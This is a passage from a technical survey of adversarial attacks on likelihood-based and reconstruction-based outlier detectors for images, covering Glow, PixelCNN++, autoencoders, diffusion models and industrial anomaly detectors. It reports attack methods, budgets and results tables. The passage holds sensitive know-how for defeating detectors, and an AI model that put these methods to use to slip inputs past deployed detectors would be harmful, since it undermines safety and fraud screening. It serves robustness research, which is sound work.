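1. Pick a random code z, produce the image g(z) and query its score.
2. Propose a new code z′ by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Query the score of g(z′). Move to z′ if the score is lower. If it is higher, move anyway with probability exp((f(g(z)) − f(g(z′))) / T).
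4. Repeat for 2,000 steps, then keep the lowest-scoring image of the whole run.

Occasional moves to a worse score let the chain escape a local minimum. For the affine and colour models, Yoon and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 outliers from each dataset.

They then computed the AUROC between the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 5,000 images that the search had found. For StyleGAN2 they also reported MinRank, the number of inliers, out of 10,000, that look more normal than the most normal-looking outlier from 1,000 chains. An ideal detector gets 10,000, while a MinRank of 0 means that the outlier looks more normal than every inlier. MinRank reflects an attacker's interests better than the AUROC does, because an attacker may need only one successful image.

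### Results for generative detectors and autoencoders

The table gives AUROCs with CelebA faces as outliers. All detectors treat CIFAR-10 as the inlier set.

| Detector | Unaltered | L-infinity attack | Affine | Colour | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| Autoencoder | 0.533 | 0.401 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
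| Normalized autoencoder | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.627 | 0.343 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.796 | 0.035 | 0.394 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| ATOM | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.867 | 0.976 | 0.771 |
| CSI | 0.890 | 0.463 | 0.892 | 0.855 | 0.484 |

Changing four colour settings was enough to make Glow and PixelCNN++ score almost every face as more normal than almost every CIFAR-10 photograph. Halving the brightness, halving the contrast and removing the colour all reduce the variation in an image, so the result fits the bias towards low contrast. Yoon and colleagues report one figure for the four settings together, which doesn't show how much effect reducing contrast alone would have. Affine changes were nearly as effective against Glow, possibly because shifting or rotating an image leaves empty areas at its edges and enlarging it smooths it.

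The autoencoder compresses an image to a short code, reconstructs it, and uses the reconstruction error as the score instead of a likelihood. Simple images are easy to reconstruct, so it has much the same weakness. Colour changes lowered its AUROC from 0.533 to 0.001. The worst-case images for all three detectors were very blurry, with large areas of a single colour.

The normalized autoencoder treats reconstruction error as the energy of a probability distribution, which makes it a proper density model. It is the most informative generative detector in the experiment because it worked reasonably well to begin with. Colour changes lowered its AUROC on faces from 0.874 to 0.343. On SVHN they lowered it less, from 0.935 to 0.704, but StyleGAN2 images lowered it to 0.005.

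MinRank on CelebA fell from 177 to 24 for Glow, from 391 to 28 for PixelCNN++ and from 616 to 39 for the normalized autoencoder. A threshold that rejected an image of rank 39 would also reject 9,961 of the 10,000 inliers. Even the ranks before the attack were low enough to pass a detector with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which accepts everything that ranks below 9,500. An attacker with a large collection of faces could therefore submit the one that scores best without editing it.

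### Why the L-infinity attack barely worked

The L-infinity attack left Glow and PixelCNN++ almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that they resist small perturbations, because of how Yoon and colleagues ran it. They kept to the black-box setting and estimated the effect of pixel changes from scores alone, over 20,000 steps. They say this should make their attack weaker than the white-box version it was modelled on, which follows exact gradients. Their budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 also lets each pixel value move by only about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas halving the brightness moves a white pixel by about 127.

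The AUROCs of both likelihood models rose slightly, whereas a successful attack would lower them. The search apparently made no progress, although even a small budget should help somewhat. In the two-pixel Gaussian, changes of at most 0.01 that bring neighbouring pixels closer together raise the log-likelihood by about 0.18 bits per dimension, close to the 0.21 gap between a typical face and a typical inlier under PixelCNN++.

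The pixel attack did work against SNGP, a classifier-based detector, cutting its AUROC from 0.882 to 0.007 on the same faces. It is unclear why the attack failed against the likelihood models. Still, the comparison shows that a search over four meaningful settings, even with a tenth of the steps, can succeed where a search over 3,072 pixel values fails.

### Comparison with classifiers and learned features

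Colour changes did much less damage to some of the detectors that do not model a density. ATOM is a classifier trained on additional outliers, including adversarially altered ones. Its AUROC on faces fell only from 0.998 to 0.976. CSI learns features from unlabelled images and measures how far a new image lies from the inliers in feature space. Its AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.855. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI resists affine and colour changes because its training probably used similar ones.

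This robustness depended on the kind of change. CSI's AUROC fell to 0.463 under the L-infinity attack, which ATOM withstood. StyleGAN2 faces reduced ATOM's AUROC to 0.771 and its MinRank from 7,517 to 1,240. On these faces, CSI had a lower AUROC (0.484) but a better MinRank (3,225). ATOM therefore handled most of the generated faces better than CSI did, but its worst failure was more severe.

Using a classifier does not by itself protect a detector from these edits. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distances in the feature space of an ordinary classifier, scored 0.993 on unaltered SVHN test images after being tuned on other SVHN images. With colour changes, it scored 0.484 on SVHN and 0.064 on faces. It tended to accept pink and cyan images, a bias unrelated to smoothness.

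### How far the results reach

Glow's AUROC fell from 0.542 to 0.001, but the detector was already close to guessing before the edit. On SVHN it started at 0.069, far below chance. At any usual threshold, most of these outliers would have passed without an edit, so the attack adds little in practice. A harder test would start from outliers that a likelihood detector catches reliably, such as CIFAR-10 photographs under a model trained on SVHN. The attacks on the normalized autoencoder and on the likelihood ratio that a change of brightness defeated are stronger evidence, because both detectors worked before the edit.

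Yoon and colleagues left out the main corrected versions of the likelihood. They could not reproduce the published results for the likelihood ratio or input complexity, and likelihood regret, a score for VAEs that needs a separate optimisation for every image, was too slow to attack. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well these corrections withstand attacks.

All the images were 32 by 32 pixels. The results on blurred photographs of 64 and 256 pixels suggest that the same bias exists at larger sizes, but those experiments involved no search and did not start from outliers. Some of the StyleGAN2 results should be interpreted cautiously, because the search sometimes found codes that produced noise instead of a realistic picture. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because they considered them clearly not inliers.

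The search takes about 2,000 queries per image, or about 19 seconds on one graphics card at the speed Yoon and colleagues measured for Glow, so it is practical for anyone with a copy of the detector. Against a remote service, thousands of near-identical queries could attract attention, and a service that answers only "accept" or "reject" doesn't return the score this search needs. The attacker can instead use fixed edits or run the search on a substitute detector. Worst-case images found against other detectors also fooled the normalized autoencoder and the Mahalanobis detector. They generally transferred best between detectors of similar design, and poorly between CSI and a classifier trained on additional outliers.

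No comparable black-box test of generative detectors seems to have followed. Work on attacks against outlier detectors has continued, and *RODEO* (2025), which trains detectors on synthetic outliers, reports that detectors still perform far worse under attack than without one. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) lists fraud detection, malware filtering and autonomous driving as areas where altered or unfamiliar inputs could do harm. It describes a fatal accident in 2016 in which a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, though no attacker was involved. The experiments on image edits all took place in laboratories, and it is not known whether anyone has used such edits against a deployed likelihood detector.

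## Gradient attacks on flows and variational autoencoders

An attacker with a copy of the model can use PGD to find small pixel changes that together raise or lower the likelihood a great deal, without fading or blurring the image. A person may see no difference between the result and the original. Pope and colleagues ran attacks in both directions on Glow and RealNVP in 2019 and knew of no earlier study. They also solved the problem exactly for the simplest flow, which helps to separate the behaviour of any density model from the failures of deep networks.

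### The strongest attack on a Gaussian

A flow with only linear layers turns Gaussian latent vectors into Gaussian images, with some mean μ and covariance matrix K. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

log p(x) = −½ (x − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (x − μ)

Pope and colleagues asked which change δ of L2 length ε lowers this most. The answer is easiest to read along the eigenvectors of K, the independent directions in which the images vary. If the image deviates from the mean by dᵢ along direction i, and the variance there is λᵢ, the best attack adds

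δᵢ = dᵢ / (2ηλᵢ − 1)

The number η is the same for all directions and is chosen so that the perturbation has length ε. Every denominator is positive, so the attack increases the image's deviation from the mean in each direction, by the largest proportion where the variance is smallest. If all the variances are equal, the image moves straight away from the mean. An image exactly at the mean has no deviation to enlarge, and the strongest perturbation lies entirely along the direction of least variance λ, lowering the log-likelihood by ε²/2λ nats. The same direction is best for an attacker who has to add one fixed pattern to every image.

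In the two-pixel Gaussian, that direction is the difference between neighbouring pixels, so the attack looks like fine noise, the opposite of smoothing.

A Gaussian's log-likelihood is quadratic in x, so doubling the attack budget can at most quadruple the loss.

### Lowering the likelihood of inliers

For the deep models, Pope and colleagues used L-infinity budgets, given here in units of the 0–255 scale. The table shows average NLLs in bits per dimension for two normally trained Glow models. The attacks ran for 32 steps on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 40 steps on 1,200 LSUN bedroom photographs.

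| ε | Glow on CIFAR-10 | Glow on LSUN bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 27.0 |
| 16 | – | 35.8 |
| 32 | – | 36.4 |

At ε = 1, no pixel value moves by more than one step, yet the average CIFAR-10 image loses 2.9 bits per dimension. That is nearly three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under the Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues. (Training on attacked images greatly reduces the effect, a defence discussed later.)

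The bedroom scores grow slowly enough to fit a Gaussian with some very thin directions, but the CIFAR-10 scores grow too fast. Under a Gaussian, doubling ε would multiply the loss by at most four. On CIFAR-10, going from ε = 2 to ε = 4 multiplies it by about 30, and going from 4 to 8 multiplies it by several thousand.

Numerical instability probably accounts for part of this. A flow is invertible in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and a layer that shrinks values strongly magnifies the rounding error when run backwards. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, passed images through a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and back. Images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN returned almost intact, but the reconstruction error was infinite for every image of uniform noise and for 38.9 per cent of photographs from TinyImageNet. The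 change-of-variables formula no longer applies to such inputs, so their likelihoods are meaningless. A Residual Flow, which limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, reconstructed images from every dataset without overflowing. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) describes a related failure in a Glow trained on faces. The model's outputs diverged to very large values once a search reached latent vectors of very low likelihood.

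Behrmann and colleagues did not test images altered to lower their likelihood, so the connection to the table is an inference. But Pope and colleagues did notice the symptom. At ε = 8 and above, repeated evaluations of their CIFAR-10 model gave different scores, some as high as 10¹⁶, while the variation at smaller budgets was negligible. The score for their example frog image rose from 1.6 to only 150 at ε = 8, which suggests that a minority of extreme images dominates the average of 2.0 million. That average is best read as meaning only that the scores are far beyond any threshold. The scores up to ε = 4 are more trustworthy and still bad.

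RealNVP was also vulnerable. At ε = 8, the average score of CelebA faces rose from 2.9 to 14.3 after 10 steps of PGD, 17.9 after 20 and 24.9 after 50, so adding steps kept strengthening the attack. The average score of LSUN bedrooms rose from 2.7 to 19.8 after 50 steps. Uniform random noise of the same size raised the scores only to 5.8 for faces and 4.8 for bedrooms, so most of the increase under PGD came from the direction of the perturbation.

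### What false alarms cost

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 legitimate inputs a day and has set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Staff then review 500 of them. If an attacker can alter one legitimate input in ten and makes the detector reject all of those, staff must review 1,450. If nobody reviews rejected inputs, the attack denies service to 950 more legitimate inputs a day.

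The consequences depend on what the detector protects. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a flow to flag unusual medical images, although it scores classifier features instead of pixels. False alarms would send ordinary scans back for manual reading. *FlowGuard* (2026) protects intrusion detection systems in energy networks from attackers who try to copy the model by querying it. It flags a query as an extraction attempt when its flow likelihood falls below the range of legitimate queries, so lowering the likelihood of an honest client's queries could cause them to be flagged.

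An operator who gets too many false alarms may relax the threshold, which lets outliers pass more easily. With the CIFAR-10 Glow, even this would not make the detector usable again, because a threshold loose enough to accept most attacked photographs would accept nearly anything. At ε = 2, these photographs average 14 bits per dimension, close to the 15.773 that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for random noise.

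The attacker needs some way to alter legitimate inputs, for example by intercepting them between the camera and the detector. Someone who only wants to get an outlier accepted doesn't need this ability.

### Raising the likelihood of outliers

Pope and colleagues started their likelihood-raising attack from uniform random noise, which likelihood detectors normally catch without fail. After 100 steps at ε = 8, one image still looked like noise but scored 4.2 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow model, against an average of 3.4 for real test images.

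A score of 4.2 would probably pass an ordinary threshold. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained a similar Glow, and 21.4 per cent of genuine CIFAR-10 test images scored worse than 4.0 under it. A threshold that rejects only 5 per cent of those images would therefore have to be higher than 4.0.

The bias towards smooth images cannot easily explain this result. In the two-pixel Gaussian, a budget of 8 steps recovers less than a quarter of the log-likelihood that uniform noise loses through differences between neighbouring pixels, so the noise would remain far less probable than any photograph. The attack on Glow seems instead to raise the likelihood by exploiting irregularities in the network, perhaps including the instability that Behrmann and colleagues found on the same kind of image.

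Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, aimed for a particular score instead of the highest one. Their paper mainly concerns classifiers, but they also attacked a Glow trained on CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels. They paired an outlier x with a real face x_in and minimised the squared difference between the two scores:

J(x) = (NLL(x) − NLL(x_in))²

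The outlier was a colour spiral with an NLL of 3.5268. For each of 160 randomly chosen faces, the attack added random noise to the spiral and then took up to 10,000 gradient steps, keeping the total change to an L2 norm of at most 10. The altered spirals and the faces had almost identical NLL histograms. Other runs began with checkerboards and produced images that looked alike but had different scores.

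An attack that matches the likelihoods of outliers to those of in-distribution data is more dangerous than one that maximises them. A defender might notice an implausibly high likelihood, but no rule based on likelihood alone can separate two groups with the same distribution of scores.

The attack allowed large changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 10 spread evenly over the image's 12,288 values moves each by about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. That would be too visible if the attack had to leave a photograph looking unchanged, but a spiral with this much noise is still clearly not a face.

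Liang and colleagues blame "holes" in the latent space. Training images are few compared with the size of that space, so an outlier can land in an empty region close to a real image's latent vector. They did not test this explanation, and the attack may not need holes. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from its centre, and the volume term adds just one more number, so the attacker can adjust 12,288 values to satisfy a single equation.

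The evidence is stronger for attacks that lower likelihood than for attacks that raise it. For lowering, there are averages over whole test sets, covering two architectures and three datasets, with a random-noise baseline and several budgets. For raising, Pope and colleagues show individual noise images, and Liang and colleagues give one histogram for 160 outliers that all began as the same spiral. These examples show that an attack can raise likelihood, but not how often it succeeds on natural outliers. Neither paper took photographs that a detector reliably rejects and measured how many the attack could get accepted.

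### A defence that raises likelihoods

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed raising the likelihood of inputs on purpose. They had found that images altered to fool a classifier usually have a low likelihood under a PixelCNN. PixelDefend therefore replaces each input with a more probable image nearby before classifying it:

maximise p(x*) subject to |x*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

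On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 steps. The defence raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0 to 46 per cent against the strongest attack they tried at ε = 8, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92 to 85 per cent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported an attack that cut the defended classifier's accuracy to 9 per cent.

The formula above also defines a likelihood-raising attack, with twice the budget that Pope and colleagues needed for noise. Purification may restore an altered photograph of a cat, but an outlier has no inlier to restore, so the defender makes it look more normal. Choi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that raising an outlier's likelihood has the opposite of the desired effect, and that Song and colleagues had tested the defence only against attacks on inliers.

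How much harm this does depends on whether the detector runs before or after the purifier. A detector that runs first still scores the original input, but one that runs second scores an image that purification has already made more likely to be accepted. Song and colleagues found that, after purification, likelihood could barely distinguish some kinds of attacked image from clean ones. They also describe an adaptive version that leaves an image alone if its likelihood is already high. That version would leave house numbers unchanged but fully purify outliers with low likelihoods.

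PixelDefend sets pixel values in order, choosing for each the most probable value within the allowed range, given those already set. It does not use gradients, although Choi and colleagues describe it as gradient ascent. Song and colleagues tried a gradient method on ten images, with 100 random starts each, and it usually lowered the likelihood. They attribute this to PixelCNN's rugged gradient landscape, which may also help explain why Yoon and colleagues' search over pixel values made no progress against PixelCNN++. An attacker with access to the model could use PixelDefend's greedy procedure instead, although Song and colleagues ran it only on inliers, both clean and altered. More recent work on purification includes *FlowPure* (2025), which uses continuous normalizing flows.

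### Accurate class-conditional models still accept attacked inputs

A class-conditional generative model learns a separate density p(x | y) for each class y and assigns an image to the class under which it is most probable. Such a model might seem hard to fool, because an attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog has to find an image that is probable as a dog, and a small change to a cat image should not be enough. A likelihood-based detector also rejects any image that is improbable under every class.

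Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect model offers no such guarantee. In their counter-example, almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and almost all of class 1 lies in a ring further out. A small fraction λ₁ of class 0 and a much smaller fraction λ₂ of class 1 lie inside the ball. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell together.

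In high dimensions this error is tiny, because nearly all of the volume is in the shell. With 3,072 dimensions, a shell of thickness 0.01, λ₁ = 10⁻³ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁶, the ball holds only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume, and the model differs from the truth by about 0.01 nats on average. Yet an attacker can move almost any point of class 0 into the ball with a step of at most 0.01. There the true odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of class 0, but the model gives odds of about 19 million to 1 in favour of class 1. The move also raises the likelihood, so the detector does not flag the point.

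A simpler problem with trained models is that the class has little effect on the likelihood. With ten classes, knowing the label shortens the encoding of an image by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, out of thousands. Ordinary training therefore does little to make a model learn the classes. Fetaya and colleagues' basic CIFAR-10 model reached 3.47 bits per dimension with an accuracy of only 56.8 per cent, and a model trained with more emphasis on classification reached 84.0 per cent at 3.53. Even in an accurate model, a gap of only about 14 nats between two classes is enough for 99.999 per cent confidence. Likelihoods vary far more than that from one image to the next, so a cat scored as a dog does not stand out as an outlier.

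Fetaya and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks on the classifier and detector together. On CIFAR-10, the budget was an L2 change of 33/255, or about 0.6/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. A gradient attack with an added penalty for detection succeeded on at most 6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 17 per cent of MNIST digits. They also adapted the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the image under attack, staying where the model gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the input. This attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

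The difference comes from the intermediate images that the attack passes through. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes and scored 100 points along each blend. On MNIST, the detector accepted all 100 points for only 0.5 per cent of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10 it did so for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs. The preference for low contrast probably contributes, since the average of two unrelated pictures has about half their variance. In the two-pixel Gaussian, halving the variance alone raises the log-likelihood by 0.36 bits per dimension.

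Fetaya and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs to find out whether the classes or the backgrounds were responsible. The model still classified 98 per cent of the digits correctly, but blends again scored as well as real images, so detail unrelated to the class is enough to make the detector fail.

### Variational autoencoders and newer flows

Most gradient attacks on VAEs have a goal other than hiding outliers. In *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017), the attacker alters an image so that the VAE reconstructs a different one of the attacker's choice. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) defends against this with hierarchical VAEs, which stack several layers of latent codes.

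Hierarchy alone does not prevent the attack. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) attacked NVAE, a deep hierarchical model of CelebA faces. They made 45 altered faces whose top-level codes matched those of other faces. The altered faces had a structural similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, but the similarity between the reconstructions of the altered and original faces was only 0.25 to 0.46.

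They also scored the altered faces with a version of the likelihood bound meant for anomaly detection. These always scored as more anomalous than real faces, so a likelihood detector might have caught them. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack was not optimised against the score. An adaptive attacker would include the bound in the objective, since it is differentiable. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) and *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) attacked NVAE and another deep model, VDVAE, but again judged success by the reconstructions. Choi and colleagues attacked the likelihood of a VAE directly, in an experiment that belongs with their ensemble defence. No one seems to have published such an attack on a hierarchical VAE.

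Flows have improved since Glow. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TarFlow, which stacks autoregressive transformations built from transformers and set new records in density estimation. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to iTARFlow, which generates images of up to 256 by 256 pixels. Better density estimation does not necessarily improve outlier detection, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that continuous flows for speech synthesis still assign high likelihoods to outliers. TarFlow's likelihood is exact and differentiable, so PGD would apply to it without modification. There appears to be no published gradient attack on the likelihood of TarFlow or iTARFlow, and it is unknown whether they share Glow's extreme sensitivity.

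## Gradient attacks on diffusion models

A diffusion model's likelihood is also differentiable, but its gradient takes far more computation than that of Glow or RealNVP. In *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) ran six gradient attacks on one such model. They concluded that its likelihood is robust, although several attacks raised it a great deal.

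### From noise to a likelihood

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that turns images into Gaussian noise. Let time t run from 0 (the image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and let pₜ be the distribution of partly noised images at time t. The network estimates the score, ∇ log pₜ(x), which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. The ordinary differential equation (ODE) that gives the model its likelihood, called the probability flow equation, uses the score to move the image without any randomness:

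dx/dt = v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)

Here f shrinks pixel values towards mid-grey, and g sets how much noise the original process adds. If the score is exact, images that follow this equation have the same distribution at every t as images with random noise added. An image x₀ ends at a point x₁ whose Gaussian density is easy to compute, and its log-likelihood is

log p(x₀) = log p₁(x₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(xₜ, t) dt

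The divergence ∇·v is the sum of ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ over all pixel values. It gives the rate at which the flow expands a small region around the moving image, so its integral corresponds to the volume term in a normalizing flow.

Computing the divergence exactly would take 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image at every moment of the path, so implementations estimate it. They draw a vector z whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and compute zᵀJz, where J is the matrix of all the derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ. The squares of z's entries equal 1 and the products of different entries cancel on average, which leaves the sum of J's diagonal, the divergence. The estimate takes only one backward pass through the network, but it introduces some random error into the divergence and therefore into the log-likelihood.

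The path has no formula, so a numerical solver follows it in short steps and calls the network at each one. To get the gradient of log p(x₀), an attacker has to differentiate through every step. Each step's divergence estimate already contains a derivative of the network, so the attack also needs second derivatives. With a solver of only 21 steps, a single iteration took Arvinte and colleagues about 34 seconds and 48 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. A full run of 500 iterations takes nearly five hours.

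Each attack used a fixed z, so that the gradient was exact and free of randomness. The result was then scored again with 1,001 solver steps and a new z at each step. An attack that had only exploited the coarse solver's errors would have failed this second test.

### Six ways to raise the likelihood

Arvinte and colleagues applied the attacks to 20 samples, targeting a public model trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table describe one example image per attack. Log-likelihood is per pixel value, and higher means more probable, unlike bits per dimension. PNG size is in bytes per pixel value, so an incompressible image has a size of about 1. Pixel budgets are in steps on the 0–255 scale.

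| Attack | Starting point | Limit | Quantity maximised | Log-likelihood | PNG size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | test image | – | – | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near-sample | test image | 8 steps | log p | 3.49 | 0.783 |
| High-complexity | test image | 8 steps | log p plus fine detail | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Reverse integration | latent vector of a test image | 0.16 per latent value | log p | 6.69 | 0.400 |
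| Random region | Gaussian noise | 20 steps | log p | 1.27 | 0.831 |
| Prior-only | Gaussian noise | 20 steps | log p₁(x₁) alone | 0.92 | 0.858 |
| Unrestricted | uniform mid-grey | valid pixel values | log p | 3.72 | 0.603 |

The near-sample attack made photographs smoother. Its example gained 1.16 per pixel value, while the PNG file shrank by only 2 per cent.

In reverse integration, the attacker changes the latent vector x₁ at the other end of the path, runs the equation backwards to get an image, and follows the gradient of that image's likelihood. Only the change to the latent vector is limited, so the pixels can change freely. The resulting images were smooth, almost single-coloured patterns, though some kept part of the original's structure. One image of a vehicle became the silhouette of a cat. Nearly all of the gain in likelihood must have come from the divergence integral, because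 moving every latent value 0.16 towards zero would raise log p₁ by only about 0.12 per value.

The unrestricted attack also produced near-monochrome images with faint shapes. When started from noise, neither attack reached the average likelihood of real test images. The prior-only version ignores the divergence integral, which makes optimisation more stable. Arvinte and colleagues judged it as effective as the full objective.

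The high-complexity attack searched for an image that is both probable and hard to compress. PNG size has no useful gradient, so the attack instead rewarded high frequencies in the image, with a weight λ. It failed to raise the likelihood of most images. For one photograph of a cat, increasing λ from 0.1 to 3 raised the PNG size from 0.794 to 0.857 and lowered the log-likelihood from 3.10 to 1.96. The trade-off was uneven between these values, as the image was both more probable and more complex at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.3.

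None of the six attacks produced an image with both a high likelihood and a high complexity. Images made without optimisation fitted the same pattern. Seven plain-coloured images scored between 4.63 and 7.55, and smooth random patterns between 6.61 and 7.46, all far above the photograph's 2.33. The score for uniform noise fell from 1.11 to −1.1 as the noise grew stronger.

### Why this is weak evidence of robustness

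Arvinte and colleagues call the estimate robust against one kind of failure, in which a complex image receives a high likelihood. But a smoothed outlier serves an attacker just as well, and the near-sample attack smoothed images with changes of at most 8 steps. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the attack's gain of 1.16 equals about 1.7 bits per dimension, which is more than the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow.

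It is unknown whether a natural outlier would gain as much, because no attack started from one. Three started from CIFAR-10 test images, which are inliers, and one from a grey image.

The two attacks from noise did start from outliers, and their failure is the best argument for robustness. On Glow, Pope and colleagues had brought a noise image close to the score of real photographs with a budget of 8 steps, while 20 steps were not enough here. But the random-region attack was the least stable of the six, and some of its runs diverged. Arvinte and colleagues see this as a sign of gradient masking, in which better points exist but the gradient no longer helps find them. A failed search in such a region is only weak evidence that a better search would also fail.

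There is more direct evidence that the optimisation fell short. The unrestricted attack could have chosen any image, including the plain-coloured one that scores 7.55, but its example scored only 3.72. Neither this attack nor reverse integration had fully converged when the run ended. If the attack missed images this easy to find, it may also have missed images that are both probable and complex.

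The experiment covers only 20 samples, one model and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and all six attacks aim to raise the likelihood, so it does not show whether small changes can make a diffusion model reject inliers, as they do with Glow. Arvinte and colleagues suggest that subtracting a measure of complexity would make the likelihood safe for outlier detection, but that depends on how the corrected score treats the attacked images.

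### The same bias in larger and newer models

Karczewski and colleagues produced their cartoon-like and blurry images with a sampler that finds high-likelihood images without differentiating through a solver. It starts from a partly noised image and denoises it as usual, but without adding fresh noise at each step. For Gaussian data this produces the most probable image that the noisy one could have come from, and for real data it approximates that image well. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the sampler's image, whatever the starting noise level. Karczewski and colleagues found that models of churches and of ImageNet photographs also assign higher likelihoods to unnatural images, as do latent diffusion models, which work on compressed codes instead of pixels.

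The reported correlation of 97 per cent between likelihood and information content comes from 192 face photographs, each at seven levels of blur, including none. Heavy blur widens the range of both quantities, so the correlation among unblurred photographs may be lower.

Another of their results suggests an attack that needs less compute. On samples from CIFAR-10 models, the likelihood from the probability flow equation correlated strongly with a standard lower bound, which can be computed without a solver, using only the network's denoising error at random noise levels. An attacker could optimise the bound in the hope of changing the likelihood too, although the correlation might not hold for images chosen to exploit it.

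Rectified flow, a form of flow matching that connects noise and images by straight lines, is used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) trained such a model on half of CIFAR-10's training set and computed likelihoods for the other half. The held-out images with the highest likelihoods were plain and easy to compress, and those with the lowest were busy. This evidence consists only of examples, but they did measure how compressed size correlates with a related quantity, the squared error when the model predicts an image from noisy versions of it. On held-out images, the correlation was 0.83 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for SVHN and 0.78 for TinyImageNet, so prediction error has much the same bias.

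The consequences for detection depend on the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) scored 256-by-256-pixel photographs with the denoising loss of a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. The detector did reasonably well on pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on a collection of textures.

The bias also affects data other than images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) used diffusion likelihoods to recognise unfamiliar protein families. The likelihoods ranked them correctly on eight of nine datasets, but the ninth contained simple interactions, which the model scored as inliers. Adding measurements of the path from input to noise, such as how direct it is, corrected the error. The test used naturally simple inputs, so it does not show how well the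 extra measurements would work against inputs that an attacker has optimised to look simple.

### Attacks on detectors that score by reconstruction

Many diffusion-based detectors use reconstruction error instead of likelihood as the anomaly score. They add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and measure the difference between the result and the original. A model trained only on images of intact products will tend to repair a scratch, which leaves a large difference at that spot.

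Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked such detectors with PGD on MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs with and without defects. No pixel value moved by more than 2 steps. The attack lowered the scores of defective products and raised those of intact ones at the same time, so the figures overstate the power of someone who controls only one of the two groups. These are average AUROCs over 15 product categories:

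| Detector | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AnoDDPM (reconstruction) | 0.832 | 0.353 |
| CFA (classifier features) | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| CFA after light purification | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| CFA after medium purification | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| CFA after heavy purification | 0.630 | 0.496 |
| AdvRAD (reconstruction) | 0.939 | 0.811 |

The three purified versions pass each image through a diffusion model before detection, using 5, 100 or 300 of its 1,000 noise steps. They have the same problem with outliers as PixelDefend. Light purification leaves the attack in place, while heavy purification removes both the attack and the defect.

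AdvRAD, the method that Cao, Lin and Chen propose, makes use of this side effect:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, up to step 100 of 1,000.
2. Estimate the noise with the network and subtract it in one go.
3. Compare the result with the original input at four resolutions, and take the largest departure from the errors usual for intact products.

The reconstruction is meant to remove both the perturbation and the defect. The score stays high because the reconstruction is compared with the original input, which still contains the defect. AnoDDPM works similarly but adds simplex noise, a smoother random pattern, which Cao, Lin and Chen blame for its weakness under attack.

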